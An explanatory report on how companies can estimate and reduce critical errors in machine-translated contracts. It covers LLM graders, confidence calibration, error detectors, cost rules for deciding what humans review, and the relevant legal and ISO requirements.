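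Those graders were models from 2024, and newer ones may well be better, but they can still disagree widely with each other. In *Diagnose, Then Repair* (Wang and Wu, 2026), seven language models checked the same 4,031 passages of online shopping text, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already corrected. Two of the models reported remaining errors in only 5.1% of the passages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported them in 31.8%, although it had made the corrections itself. Wang and Wu think it may apply stricter standards or report errors where there are none. In either case, a company that switched graders could see its measured error rate rise sixfold without any change in the translations. Wang and Wu also claim that their main evaluator, Claude Opus 4.5, agreed strongly with human annotators, but they publish no figures for this.

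Language model graders seem more dependable for choosing between two systems. In Radunovic's study, native speakers of seven languages preferred GPT-4's translations to those of Microsoft's Azure Translator, and the language model grader also rated GPT-4's higher. But the grader's scores covered a narrower range than the speakers' scores, and Radunovic recommends using it only for rough monitoring.

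False alarms are a particular problem when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 clauses (0.5%) contain a critical error. A grader that finds 80% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other clauses will flag 40 real errors and 199 sound clauses. The company would see an error rate of 2.4%, nearly five times the true one.

The company can correct for this if it knows how often the grader is wrong. It can estimate that rate by planting errors in correct translations, for example by deleting a "not" or swapping the parties, and counting how many the grader finds. *XQ-MEval* (2026) uses planted errors to test automatic metrics. An AI system introduces errors of known types, and native speakers confirm that each change is an error. Planted errors are probably easier to spot than the ones translation software makes, so the test may overstate how many errors the grader would find in real contract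 translations.

A more realistic test is to have annotators check a random sample of the clauses that the grader passed. The 3/n rule applies here too, so if they check 600 clauses and find nothing wrong, up to 0.5% of all the clauses that the grader passed could still contain a critical error.

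## Finding the wrong clauses by software

Software can score each clause in a contract for the risk that it is mistranslated, so that a reviewer reads the riskiest clauses first. Some scores come from the translation system itself, and others from fixed rules or a second model.

### Signs of doubt in the translation system

Some services show users the probability of every token in a translation. A program could use these probabilities to flag the clause in the earlier example, where the network gave "withdraw from" 40%, "terminate" 35% and "suspend" 25%.

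The program has to combine the probabilities of a clause's tokens into one score, and the method affects which clauses it flags. Suppose a clause has twelve tokens, eleven with a probability of 99% and one, the verb, with 40%. The average is 94%, which looks safe, while using the lowest probability as the score would reveal the problem. Multiplying all twelve gives 36%, but a product also falls as clauses get longer. A harmless clause of 40 tokens at 98% each would score only 45%.

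A low probability may mean only that there are several good ways to say the same thing. If "refund" and "reimburse" each get 50%, either word is fine. High probabilities for a wrong translation are more dangerous, and a network may give every token 99% when it replaces an unusual clause with a similar common one.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measured how well such scores separate wrong answers from right ones on school mathematics problems. The measure is the chance that a random wrong answer is scored as more doubtful than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. For three small models, a score based on how widely the probability was spread over possible tokens reached 0.77 to 0.85. A score based on the probability of the chosen tokens reached 0.79 for one model, but 0.50 and 0.48 for the other two. Translation is probably harder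 to judge this way because a clause, unlike a sum, has many right answers.

If a service hides the probabilities, the buyer can ask the model how sure it is. But the model writes "95%" in the same way as any other text, and nothing forces the number to match its error rate. *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), which describes a system for translating classical texts, gives a reason for caution about such numbers. A language model listed the errors in each translation and also gave an overall score. On 96.4% of the items, that score differed from the score implied by its list of errors, by 16 points on average.

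A third method is to translate the contract several times and look for clauses whose meaning changes. With the three verbs above, there is a 98% chance that five translations will not all agree. But if the network gives a wrong word a probability of 99%, all five will contain it 95% of the time. The same thing happened in the SimpleQA experiment, where the wrong answers that passed the consistency check were those the model had given twice.

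### When 99% confidence means 99%

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the actual frequency. Of all the answers it gives with 90% confidence, 90% are right. To test this, the company can group clauses by stated confidence and count the critical errors in each group. Suppose it did so for last year's 10,000 clauses and found 50 critical errors:

| Stated confidence that the clause has no critical error | Clauses | Errors expected | Errors found | Actual share without errors |
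|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 8,000 | 8 | 20 | 99.75% |
| 99% | 1,900 | 19 | 18 | 99.05% |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 12 | 88% |

In the top group, the stated confidence is only 0.15 percentage points too high, but the group contains more than twice as many errors as that confidence implies. These are the clauses that the system rated safest, and they contain 20 critical errors, two fifths of the total. The company could correct the stated confidence by reading 99.9% as 99.75%, but the order of the clauses wouldn't change, so those 20 errors would still be at the bottom of the reviewer's list.

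A system can also be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in finding errors. If it gives every clause a confidence score of 99.5%, and 99.5% of the clauses are translated correctly, its confidence matches its accuracy, but the scores can't show which clauses are wrong because they are all the same.

Pretraining tends to calibrate a model's probabilities for text, as the proof about hallucinations assumes. Those probabilities describe which words are likely to come next, so a company that wants to know whether a clause has the right legal effect still has to test the model's confidence figures on its own contracts.

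### Scoring a translation without a correct version

Quality estimation software predicts how good a translation is without a correct translation to compare it with. Some programs, such as COMETKiwi, are learned metrics. Language model graders can do the same job.

Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, compared five signals on translations from Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures. Three language models translated 15,493 passages into English. The signals were:

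- how rare the wording of the original was
- how far apart the original and the translation were in an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning
- how much the three translations differed
- how well a translation back into Pali matched the original
- a score from a separate panel of stronger language models

The panel's score worked best. A reviewer who read only the 10% of passages it rated riskiest would have found 81.6% of the major errors. Scores from models of the same class as the translators were still useful but clearly worse, even though no model scored its own work. Disagreement between translations and back-translation added little.

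The 81.6% figure comes from a sample in which language models, aided by a human translation, had also decided which translations contained major errors. Models that make similar mistakes could therefore inflate this figure. Metzger labelled 500 passages himself as a check, and the panel's score was still the best of the five signals.

A company can calculate how rare the original's wording is before translating anything. Passages with rare wording failed more often, but many errors were in ordinary passages.

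For a contract, it makes more sense to ask for the risk of a critical error than for a score of overall quality.

### Accepting some clauses and checking the rest

Selective prediction means accepting a system's output only where its confidence passes a threshold, and referring the rest to a human. Suppose a detector flags 20% of a contract's 200 clauses and catches 80% of the critical errors, and the reviewer corrects every error in the 40 flagged clauses. At an error rate of 0.5%, the contract has one critical error on average, and the detector misses 0.2 of it. The 160 unflagged clauses then have an error rate of

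0.2 / 160 = 0.125%

and the chance that they contain at least one critical error is

1 − 0.99875^160 ≈ 18%

Without any review, the chance that a contract contained a critical error was 63%. Reading 40 clauses at random would lower it only to 55%, so the detector does much better than random selection. But with the detector, nearly one contract in five would still contain an undetected critical error.

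A higher threshold sends more clauses to the reviewer. The table shows what this might cost, with the detector's performance at the other thresholds also invented:

| Clauses reviewed | Share accepted unread | Critical errors caught | Error rate among accepted clauses | Chance that at least one remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.5% | 63% |
| 20 | 90% | 60% | 0.22% | 33% |
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 0.125% | 18% |
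| 80 | 60% | 90% | 0.083% | 10% |
| 120 | 40% | 95% | 0.063% | 5% |

When the error rate among accepted clauses is plotted against the share accepted, the curve for a good detector falls steeply as soon as the reviewer takes over the first few clauses. The curve for a useless detector is flat, because the accepted clauses are no safer than the others.

Each further error takes more reading to find. In the table, the reviewer reads about 33 clauses per error for the first 20 errors, 100 for the next 20, then 400, and 800 for the last 40. To bring the chance of a remaining error down to 5%, the reviewer has to read more than half of the contract.

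The company also has to know that the detector really catches 80% of critical errors. If the detector caught 16 of 20 real critical errors in a test, its true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The 18% in the example could then be as low as 6% or as high as 35%. Even this small test is expensive. At an error rate of 0.5%, annotators would have to check about 4,000 clauses to find 20 critical errors.

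### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal methods set the threshold so that the miss rate has a mathematical limit. Suppose annotators have collected 19 clauses with critical errors, and the detector has given each a risk score. If a new faulty clause is of the same kind, its score is equally likely to take any of 20 places in the order: below all 19, between the lowest two, and so on up to the top. It has a 1 in 20 chance of coming last. If the company flags every clause that scores at least as high as the lowest of the 19, it will therefore miss a new faulty clause at most 5% of the time. In general, with n known faulty clauses and a threshold at the k-th lowest score,

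chance of missing a new faulty clause ≤ k / (n + 1)

This holds for any detector, but a bad one achieves it by flagging far too many clauses. If the lowest-scoring of the 19 faulty clauses has the same score as a typical sound clause, the reviewer will have to read about half of the contract.

The company needs at least 99 known faulty clauses to promise a miss rate of 1%. If 0.5% of clauses are faulty, annotators would have to check nearly 20,000 clauses to find that many, and the company has only 10,000.

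The guarantee is also an average over all faulty clauses. A detector could catch every wrong number, miss a third of the misplaced exceptions, and still miss no more than 5% of faulty clauses overall if misplaced exceptions were rare. In a contract full of exceptions, it could miss far more than 5%.

Most importantly, new documents have to resemble the ones the company used to set the threshold. If the 19 faulty clauses come from contracts for machines and the company starts to license software, the formula no longer applies. The same is true if the provider replaces the translation model, because the new model may make different errors. If ten of the 19 clauses contain the same mistranslated term from one contract, the company has fewer than 19 separate examples. The scores may look normal even when the guarantee fails, so the company has to notice the change in its documents.

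*Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation* uses the same reasoning to put a range around a translation's quality score. A wide range is a warning not to rely on the score, though the range has the same limitations as the threshold.

### Rules for numbers, dates, terms and missing text

A rule-based check applies fixed rules that a programmer wrote, and it can find errors that hardly affect a quality score. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes translations in which software wrongly put Hindi digits into code, equations and web addresses. When the developers removed one instruction from their request to the software, the digit errors that a rule detected fell from 1,012 to 607, but the average quality score rose only from 96.0 to 96.1.

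For a contract, a program can run several checks of this kind:

| Check | Error it can catch | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare every number | "EUR 1,000" where the original has 10,000 | The right amount, owed by the wrong party |
| Convert dates to one format | "3 April 2027" for 04.03.2027 | "Ten business days" for ten *Werktage* |
| Look up defined terms in a list | "Merchandise" where the list has "the Goods" | A wrong term in the list itself |
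| Count sentences and compare lengths | A missing sentence about late notice of defects | A missing *nicht* |
| Count negations | A missing *nicht* | An exception attached to the wrong part of the clause |

Rules also raise false alarms. The correct translation of *sofern nicht* is "unless", which contains no "not", so a program that counts negations would flag it. A search for *Ware* that ignores capital letters also finds *Software*.

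Software that checks the numbers in a translation also has to compare the words around them. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists mistakes in translated test questions. In the Danish version of a question about American property law, a "200-acre tract" was 200 acres in one place and 200 hectares, about two and a half times as much land, in another. In the French version of a history question, 600 to 1450 CE became 600 to 1450 BCE. The digits were correct in both translations, so comparing digits alone would have missed these errors.

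Language models are worse at converting numbers than at copying them. *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on ten types of number in business texts. The models translated about 99% of decimals correctly in both directions. For large units they averaged 82% from English into Chinese and 78% from Chinese into English. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands and hundred millions, so the model has to calculate. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, turned total assets of $350 billion into $35 billion. German can also cause errors, because a German *Billion* is an English trillion.

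The program can also correct the number. Tang and colleagues did this for large units. A language model picked out the matching numbers from the original and the translation, a program converted them, and the result replaced any number that was wrong. This worked better than explaining the conversion in the request or asking the model to translate step by step.

*Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (Kaye, 2026) tested similar methods on dates, times and numbers in English and German, using five models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Correcting the output by rule lowered the average score from 50.3% to 26.9%, while explaining the conventions in the request raised it to 53.3%. Half the marks were for correct formatting, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that half the values were wrong. The best model scored 88% on numbers from German into English, but only 50%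 after the rules rewrote its output.

The difference may arise because Tang and colleagues' rules converted one well-defined kind of number, while Kaye's had to recognise and rewrite many formats. For a contract, it seems safer to have a rule flag a number and a person correct it, because a false alarm wastes a minute, while a wrong correction can create a critical error.

### Translating the translation back

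In back-translation, software translates the translation back into the original language, and someone compares the result with the original. This suits a person who wrote the original and cannot read the translation. If the buyer sends the supplier an English amendment with a German translation, a second system can translate the German back into English, and the buyer can compare the two English texts. Back-translation helps less with the supplier's own German contract, because the buyer cannot read German and software would have to do the comparison.

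Software seems to compare two texts in the same language fairly well. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for translation by language models, three small models compared English sentences with versions that had been translated into another language and back. On 300 of these pairs, the models' average score correlated at 0.78 with the average score from three professional annotators.

Some errors disappear when a translated contract is translated back into its original language. A literal German translation of "time is of the essence" loses the legal effect of the phrase, yet a literal translation of the German produces "time is of the essence" again. The same can happen with "consideration", which becomes *Gegenleistung* and then "consideration". The buyer would see a perfect match. The second translation can also introduce new errors, which make a correct clause look wrong.

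### A second model as checker

Critical error detection is the task of deciding whether a translation changes the meaning of the original in a way that matters. The detector reads a sentence and its translation and answers only "error" or "no error". Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, tested language models on three collections of English sentences with German translations. The table gives their results on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance:

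| Collection | Sentences with an error | GPT-4o with a plain instruction | GPT-4o-mini with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT-21 | 30% | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| WMT-22 | 5.5% | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| SynCED-EnDe, which includes planted errors | 50% | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Both models did very well on the collection with planted errors and much worse on WMT-21, where the changes in meaning are subtler. The gap is a reason not to test a detector on planted errors alone. The extra training used examples from the same three collections, so the last column shows how a detector does on kinds of text that are more familiar to it than a private contract would be.

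Chopra and colleagues don't report what share of the errors each detector caught, but their other scores for WMT-21 allow an estimate. The trained GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o with a plain instruction each caught about 65% of the errors. The trained detector was better mainly because it wrongly flagged about 15% of the sound translations, compared with about 31% for GPT-4o.

If those rates held for the 200-clause contract, the trained detector would flag about 30 clauses, and there would be a 30% chance that at least one of the unflagged clauses contained a critical error. Only about one in 50 flagged clauses would contain a critical error.

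The instructions to the detector matter too. Some of those in the experiment told the model to answer "no error" if it was uncertain, but a detector for contracts should flag a clause when it is uncertain. With one such instruction, the large open model GPT-OSS-120B caught only about a tenth of the errors in WMT-21, though that instruction differed from the plain one in other ways, and GPT-4o did slightly better with a similar one. The error categories listed were toxic language, safety risks, names, negation or sentiment, and numbers. A translation that makes the buyer pay instead of the supplier doesn't clearly belong to any of them, so a company should write its own list based on legal effect. A detector that reads one sentence at a time also cannot check whether a defined term stays the same throughout the contract.

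A company that is not allowed to send its contracts to an outside service could run a smaller detector on its own computers. Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Can You Go?*, tested models that run on a laptop. The best model's scores on WMT-21 imply that it caught about half of the errors, and the smallest models tended to miss wrong names and numbers. These results are somewhat uncertain because a few of the published scores contradict each other.

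Checkers are weak on some errors that matter in contracts. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared the errors marked by four language models with those marked by professional annotators. For mistranslations, the models' agreement with the annotators was 0.32 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the annotators' agreement with each other (0.37). For omissions, the annotators reached 0.36, but three of the four models were at 0.15 or below. All four models were at zero for currency formats, and none was above 0.10 for date formats, though the annotators hardly agreed with each other on these either, and such errors were rare in the test. Simple rules can often find omissions and format errors, so it makes sense to combine them with a model.

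False alarms are also a problem in practice when errors are rare. Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, used GPT-5.2 to look for mistakes in the reasoning that a small model wrote before translating. Bilingual annotators confirmed 93% of the mistakes it flagged for translations into Urdu but only 50% for Spanish. Nearly all the Urdu translations had a major error, while most of the Spanish ones were sound. A good German-English system would be closer to the Spanish case.

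### When both models make the same mistake

The model that made the translation is probably the worst one to check it. In a test on medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even when the answers weren't labelled as their own. In *FiRE* (2026), GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B chose their own translations more often than human annotators chose those same translations. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) reports that this bias is stronger in languages with little training data, where each model uses a narrow set of expressions.

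The size of the bias is disputed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured bias to the grader being unsure. The reason for the bias hardly matters for a contract, because a checker that is unsure about the same clause as the translator still lets the error through.

A different model can also make the same error, since both may have learned from much the same texts. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often this happens, using multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. In a collection of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In another collection of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors,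 but so did accurate models from different companies.

Asking more models doesn't necessarily help. When models failed on the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was often outvoted.

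A different kind of grader may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper type of automatic grader and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. The paper lists shared training and overly literal reading of instructions among the possible causes.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Three leading models from different companies checked whether long pieces of work met a list of requirements, and their wrong verdicts overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks.

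The closest evidence to the contract case also points this way. Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026), in *From Outliers to Errors*, had four leading models translate 1,700 Pali passages and found major errors in 150 of them. Only one model was wrong in 132 of these passages, two were wrong in 17, three were wrong in one, and all four were never wrong together. If the models had failed independently, about six passages would have had errors from two or more models. The actual number was 18, about three times as many but still a small minority of the 150. The study may have missed some errors, because it examined only translations that differed clearly from three published ones, and a missing "not" might not change a text enough to stand out.

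Models can also make the same mistake when the instructions are clear. In one of the tests by Almaghout and colleagues, the translations were meant to be in Egyptian Arabic, but about 60% were in Modern Standard Arabic. Under the instructions, those translations should have scored zero. Human annotators gave them zero, but the four language models consistently gave them high scores.

Suppose the company adds a second checker that also catches 80% of critical errors. If the two checkers fail independently, both miss the same error 4% of the time, and the chance that an error remains in the contract falls from 18% to about 4%. If the second checker misses half of the errors that the first one missed, the chance falls only to about 10%. In either case, the reviewer may have up to 80 clauses to read instead of 40. To learn which case applies, the company has to test the second checker on real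 errors that the first one missed and count how many it catches.

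## Deciding what a human must review

Software can rank a contract's clauses by risk, but someone has to decide which ones a person should check. That decision depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do.

### When review is worth its price

For each clause, the company needs four numbers:

- p, the chance that the translation contains a critical error
- r, the share of critical errors that a reviewer catches
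- L, the average loss from a critical error that nobody notices
- C, the cost of reviewing the clause

Without review, the company loses p × L on average. With review, it pays C and still loses p × (1 − r) × L on average, because the reviewer misses some errors. Review is cheaper when

C + p × (1 − r) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p × r × L > C

Suppose p is 0.5%, as in the earlier examples, a bilingual reviewer catches 70% of critical errors, and the review costs €5 a clause. The 70% is an assumption, and the real figure depends on how the reviewer works. Review then pays for itself when the loss is above

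5 / (0.005 × 0.7) ≈ €1,430

Reviewing a liability clause or an internal summary costs €5. If an error in the liability clause would cost €200,000, reviewing it saves €700 on average. An error in the summary might waste €200 of staff time, so reviewing it saves only 70 cents on average.

Most contracts contain clauses of both kinds. The 200 clauses of the supply contract might divide up like this:

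| Clauses | Loss from an error in one clause | Average saving from reviewing them all | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on liability, price and termination | €200,000 | €7,000 | €50 |
| 40 on delivery, inspection and notices | €5,000 | €700 | €200 |
| 150 others | €200 | €105 | €750 |

Reviewing the first 50 clauses costs €250 and saves €7,700 on average, while reviewing the other 150 costs €750 and saves €105. The buyer can usually sort the clauses using the machine translation, but a bad enough error could lead them to put a clause in the wrong row, or the translation could omit a clause altogether. It therefore makes sense for the reviewer to skim the whole German text first, even if they will compare only 50 clauses in detail.

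Software that flags likely errors changes p, the probability that a clause contains a critical error. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 40 of the 200 clauses and caught 80% of the critical errors, so 2% of the flagged clauses and 0.125% of the others contained one. Review pays when an error would cost more than a threshold, which falls to about €360 for a flagged clause and rises to about €5,700 for an unflagged one. A clause in which an error could cost €200,000 therefore needs review even if the software doesn't flag it.

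C should include any cost of delay. If waiting for the reviewer means losing a €400 discount, that adds €8 to the cost of reviewing each of the 50 clauses, and the break-even loss rises from €1,430 to about €3,700. L should include every use of the text. An error that costs €200 in one contract costs €10,000 if the clause belongs to a template for 50 contracts, so the clause is well worth reviewing.

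### Where the rule fails

The company may not know p, since measuring it takes thousands of clauses. But it can turn the rule around and ask how high p would have to be for review to pay:

p > C / (r × L)

Reviewing the liability clause is worth its cost if the software makes a critical error in more than 0.0036% of such clauses, or one in 28,000. Annotators would have to check about 84,000 clauses without finding a critical error to show that the rate is lower, so the company should simply review the clause. For the internal summary, the threshold is 3.6%, so review wastes money unless the software is very bad.

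The uncertainty matters most for clauses in between. If an error would cost €2,000, review pays when p is above 0.36%. In the earlier example, the rates were 0.1% for easy contracts and 4.1% for hard ones, so this clause would need review only in a hard contract. A buyer who can't tell which kind they have should probably assume it is hard, since an unnecessary review wastes only €5.

Another difficulty is that some losses have no upper limit. Suppose an error in a safety clause usually costs €1,000, but in one case in a hundred it leads to an accident that costs €5 million. The average loss is then about €51,000. Someone who used the usual €1,000 in the formula would decide not to review the clause, even though the average loss is far above the break-even point.

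Even a correct estimate of the average loss can mislead a small company. A multinational with thousands of contracts can absorb a €5 million loss, but the same loss would bankrupt a company with €1 million in assets. The smaller company therefore has reason to pay for more review than the formula indicates, just as people buy insurance that costs more than their average claim.

The rule also assumes that whoever pays for the review bears the loss from a bad translation. This is often untrue when a public authority or a charity translates for someone else. TRT World describes a Brazilian asylum seeker it calls Carlos, who could not read and filled out his application in a California detention centre with a translation app. Samara Zuza, a volunteer translator who later helped him, found wrong place names and reversed sentences in the form that went to the court. She believes these errors led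 to the rejection of his first attempts to get out of detention, where he spent six months.

Carlos left detention in 2020, so this is evidence about old software, and nobody can be sure that a better translation would have freed him sooner. But the problem with the cost rule doesn't depend on the software. If a detention centre counts only its own losses, L is close to zero and review is never worth its cost. The centre also has to count the applicant's lost months, but those are hard to price, so in such cases it is better to require review than to calculate whether it is worthwhile. A company faces the same problem when it translates the safety instructions for a machine, because its workers bear most of the risk.

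Finally, some errors can't be undone, such as a wrong delivery date that the buyer notices only after signing. When errors are reversible, a company can start without review and add it where problems appear. That approach doesn't work for signing a contract, missing a notice deadline or disclosing a secret. A person should check the relevant clauses before any of these can happen, even if the formula indicates that review is unnecessary.

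### Levels of review

After a bilingual reviewer has caught 70% of the errors, 0.15% of the clauses are still wrong. Suppose a lawyer who reads German and knows the governing law then checks the translation for €20 a clause and catches 70% of the remaining errors. This second check saves more than it costs if the loss from a wrong clause is above 20 / (0.0015 × 0.7), or about €19,000.

With these assumptions, the cost rule leads to four levels of review:

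| Level | Who compares the translation with the original | Loss from one wrong clause | Typical use | Chance that a 200-clause contract still has a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | Nobody | Up to €360 | Deciding whether an offer is worth pursuing | 63% |
| Flagged clauses | A translator, for the clauses that software flags | €360 to €5,700 | Routine orders and progress reports | 36% |
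| Full bilingual review | A translator, for every clause | €5,700 to €19,000 | Negotiating or signing a modest contract | 26% |
| Full bilingual review with a lawyer | A translator and then a lawyer, for every clause | Above €19,000 | Signing a major contract, or a translation that will be binding | 9% |

The percentages in the last column are based on the assumption that errors are independent. The figure for flagged clauses is twice the 18% in the earlier example, because in that example the reviewer corrects every error in the clauses they read.

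The 9% also depends on the lawyer finding the errors that the translator missed as reliably as the translator found the rest. The lawyer may do worse if both of them overlook the same misplaced exception, but may do better with legal terms, where the lawyer knows things that the translator doesn't.

A company can apply different levels of review to different parts of one contract. In the supply contract above, a translator could compare the 50 most important clauses for €250, and the lawyer could then check the ten that might cost €200,000 each, for another €200. Any clause that could lead to an injury, a ruinous loss or an irreversible step belongs in the last row, whatever its average loss.

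Reading only the English text cannot replace any of the last three levels, because the reader has no way to notice a missing *nicht*.

### The case for leaving text unreviewed

Suppose a company translates 1,000 passages of internal correspondence, and a critical error in any of them would cost €200. Without review, the errors would cost €1,000 on average. Reviewing everything would cost €5,000 and prevent €700 of that loss. The company would do better to spend the money on having a lawyer review its largest contracts.

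Much of this text would go untranslated if a human had to review every translation. In Our Languages' *Machine translation and AI in legal translation* (2026), Ann Marie Boulanger, a certified translator who teaches at McGill University, describes a severe shortage of qualified legal translators in Canada. She thinks machine translation can give lawyers a preliminary understanding of a large collection of documents before a trial, though ideally a legal translator would refine the output afterwards. The US government's *Introduction to translation technology* similarly suggests using eTranslation, the European Commission's online tool, to get the gist of a text.

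Review can also do harm, because people introduce critical errors too, as the sworn translators did when they changed "after" to "until". If a reviewer removes 70% of the software's errors but adds a new one to one clause in 2,000, review still helps a great deal when the software gets 0.5% of clauses wrong. If the software got only 0.05% wrong, the reviewer would add more critical errors than they removed. Nobody has shown that any system is that accurate on contracts, but the case against review will get stronger if software improves and reviewers don't.

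The best argument for reviewing even low-stakes text is that a colleague may later use a rough translation for something important, such as working out a deadline. The company can reduce this risk by labeling the top of every page "unreviewed machine translation" and keeping such files separate from the checked ones.

Boulanger also warns that text which "sounds" legal can create a false sense of security. Readers may therefore underestimate both p and L, and they won't correct their estimates if nobody notices the errors. A company that leaves most of its text unreviewed should still have someone check a small random sample occasionally. This is much cheaper than full review and could reveal that the formula's assumptions are badly wrong.

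### What the rules require

The main rules on human review mostly don't apply to a supply contract between two companies:

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Does it apply to the supply contract? |
|---|---|---|
| US health-care rule, 45 CFR 92.201 | Nearly all US health-care organisations, when they communicate with patients and the public | No |
| Court and sworn-translation rules | Anyone who submits a foreign-language document | Only if the contract becomes evidence or goes to an authority that requires a certified translation |
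| ISO 17100 and ISO 18587 | Translation providers that adopt them | Only if the buyer orders a translation that complies with them |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | No |

The US health-care rule is the most explicit about machine translation. It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. The National Health Law Program (2024), an advocacy group, explains that the regulations of April 2024 apply to virtually all entities in the health-care system. According to eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, in the version of 20 July 2026, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

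- The text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Any one of these conditions is enough to require human review, even if the review is expensive. The rule protects individuals with limited English. If it extended to business in general, the last condition alone would cover almost every contract. A hospital that uses software to translate a payment agreement for a Spanish-speaking patient almost certainly must have a translator review it. The rule doesn't apply when the same hospital uses software to read a German manufacturer's contract for a scanner.

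The US health department reached this position gradually. Slator's *US Endorses Post-Edited Machine Translation Obamacare Rules* reports that the department refused to ban automated translation in an earlier set of rules because a ban might stifle innovation. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that when the department later proposed mandatory review, it acknowledged that the technology had improved but argued that an inaccurate translation could still have serious consequences. The department also cited studies that found unacceptably high error rates. Those studies predate current language models, so they are weak evidence about today's software. The argument about consequences is stronger because it concerns L rather than p.

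Courts and public authorities often require a certified or sworn translation, which a translator vouches for in writing. Under section 142 of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure, a court can order a translation by a translator whom a German state has authorised or publicly appointed. If the translator certifies it, the court treats it as correct and complete unless someone proves otherwise. US immigration authorities accept a foreign-language document only with a full English translation, and the translator must certify that the translation is complete and accurate and that they are competent to translate.

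These rules cover who takes responsibility for the translation, not how it was produced. A translator can generally start from a machine draft, but the software can't sign the certificate. The certificate doesn't show how carefully the translator compared the translation with the original.

A similar requirement applies to a few private contracts from the start. A sale of land in Germany has to take place before a notary, who normally reads the contract aloud. If one of the parties doesn't know the language, the notary has to translate it for them or bring in an interpreter. A contract for the sale of goods has no such safeguard, and two companies can sign one in a language neither of them reads.

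### What the translation standards add

A buyer can require a human check by ordering a translation that complies with a published standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has two relevant standards. Both are voluntary, and they set requirements for the process and the people involved but don't limit the number of errors in the translation.

ISO 17100, *Translation services* (2015), covers translation by people. It uses "revision" for comparing the translation with the original and "review" for reading the translation alone. A buyer who orders a "review" under this standard could therefore get a check that does not catch a missing *nicht*. Revisers need the same qualifications as translators, for example a translation degree or five years of full-time experience, and must have worked in the subject area. According to Balbo's *Planned Revision of ISO 17100*, the standard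 also requires the reviser to be someone other than the translator.

ISO 17100 explicitly excludes machine translation that a person has corrected, a process called post-editing. The boundary is odd, though, because a translator could make identical changes to the same text and have them count as post-editing or not, depending on the software. Correcting a contract that software has already translated in full counts, but working in a program that suggests a machine translation for each sentence and accepting the suggestion doesn't.

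ISO 18587 (ISO, 2017), the standard for post-editing, distinguishes full post-editing, which should produce a text comparable to a human translation, from light post-editing, which aims only for a text that people can understand. Its requirements apply to full post-editing, which is the level a contract needs. A light post-editor might leave "The buyer reimburses the supplier" alone because it is understandable, even if it mistranslates the source.

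People in the industry disagree about whether post-editing also needs a second person. Balbo reports a debate over whether it is equivalent to revision, since the post-editor has already compared the two texts, or more like a first translation that nobody has revised. For a contract, the cost rule is a better way to decide than the definitions. If a second reader catches 70% of what the post-editor missed and costs another €5 a clause, the extra check is worth paying for when a missed error would lose more than about €4,800.

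ISO is revising both standards. According to Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, the new ISO 18587 will give more weight to risk assessment and include guidance on whether a text is suitable for post-editing. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, published a draft in September with annexes on suitability and automatic quality estimation, and a section on revision. Crossley expected the final version in October 2026, but DIN is accepting comments on the draft until 11 November, so a buyer ordering a translation now should refer to the 2017 edition.

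### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

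These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems for the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety laws.

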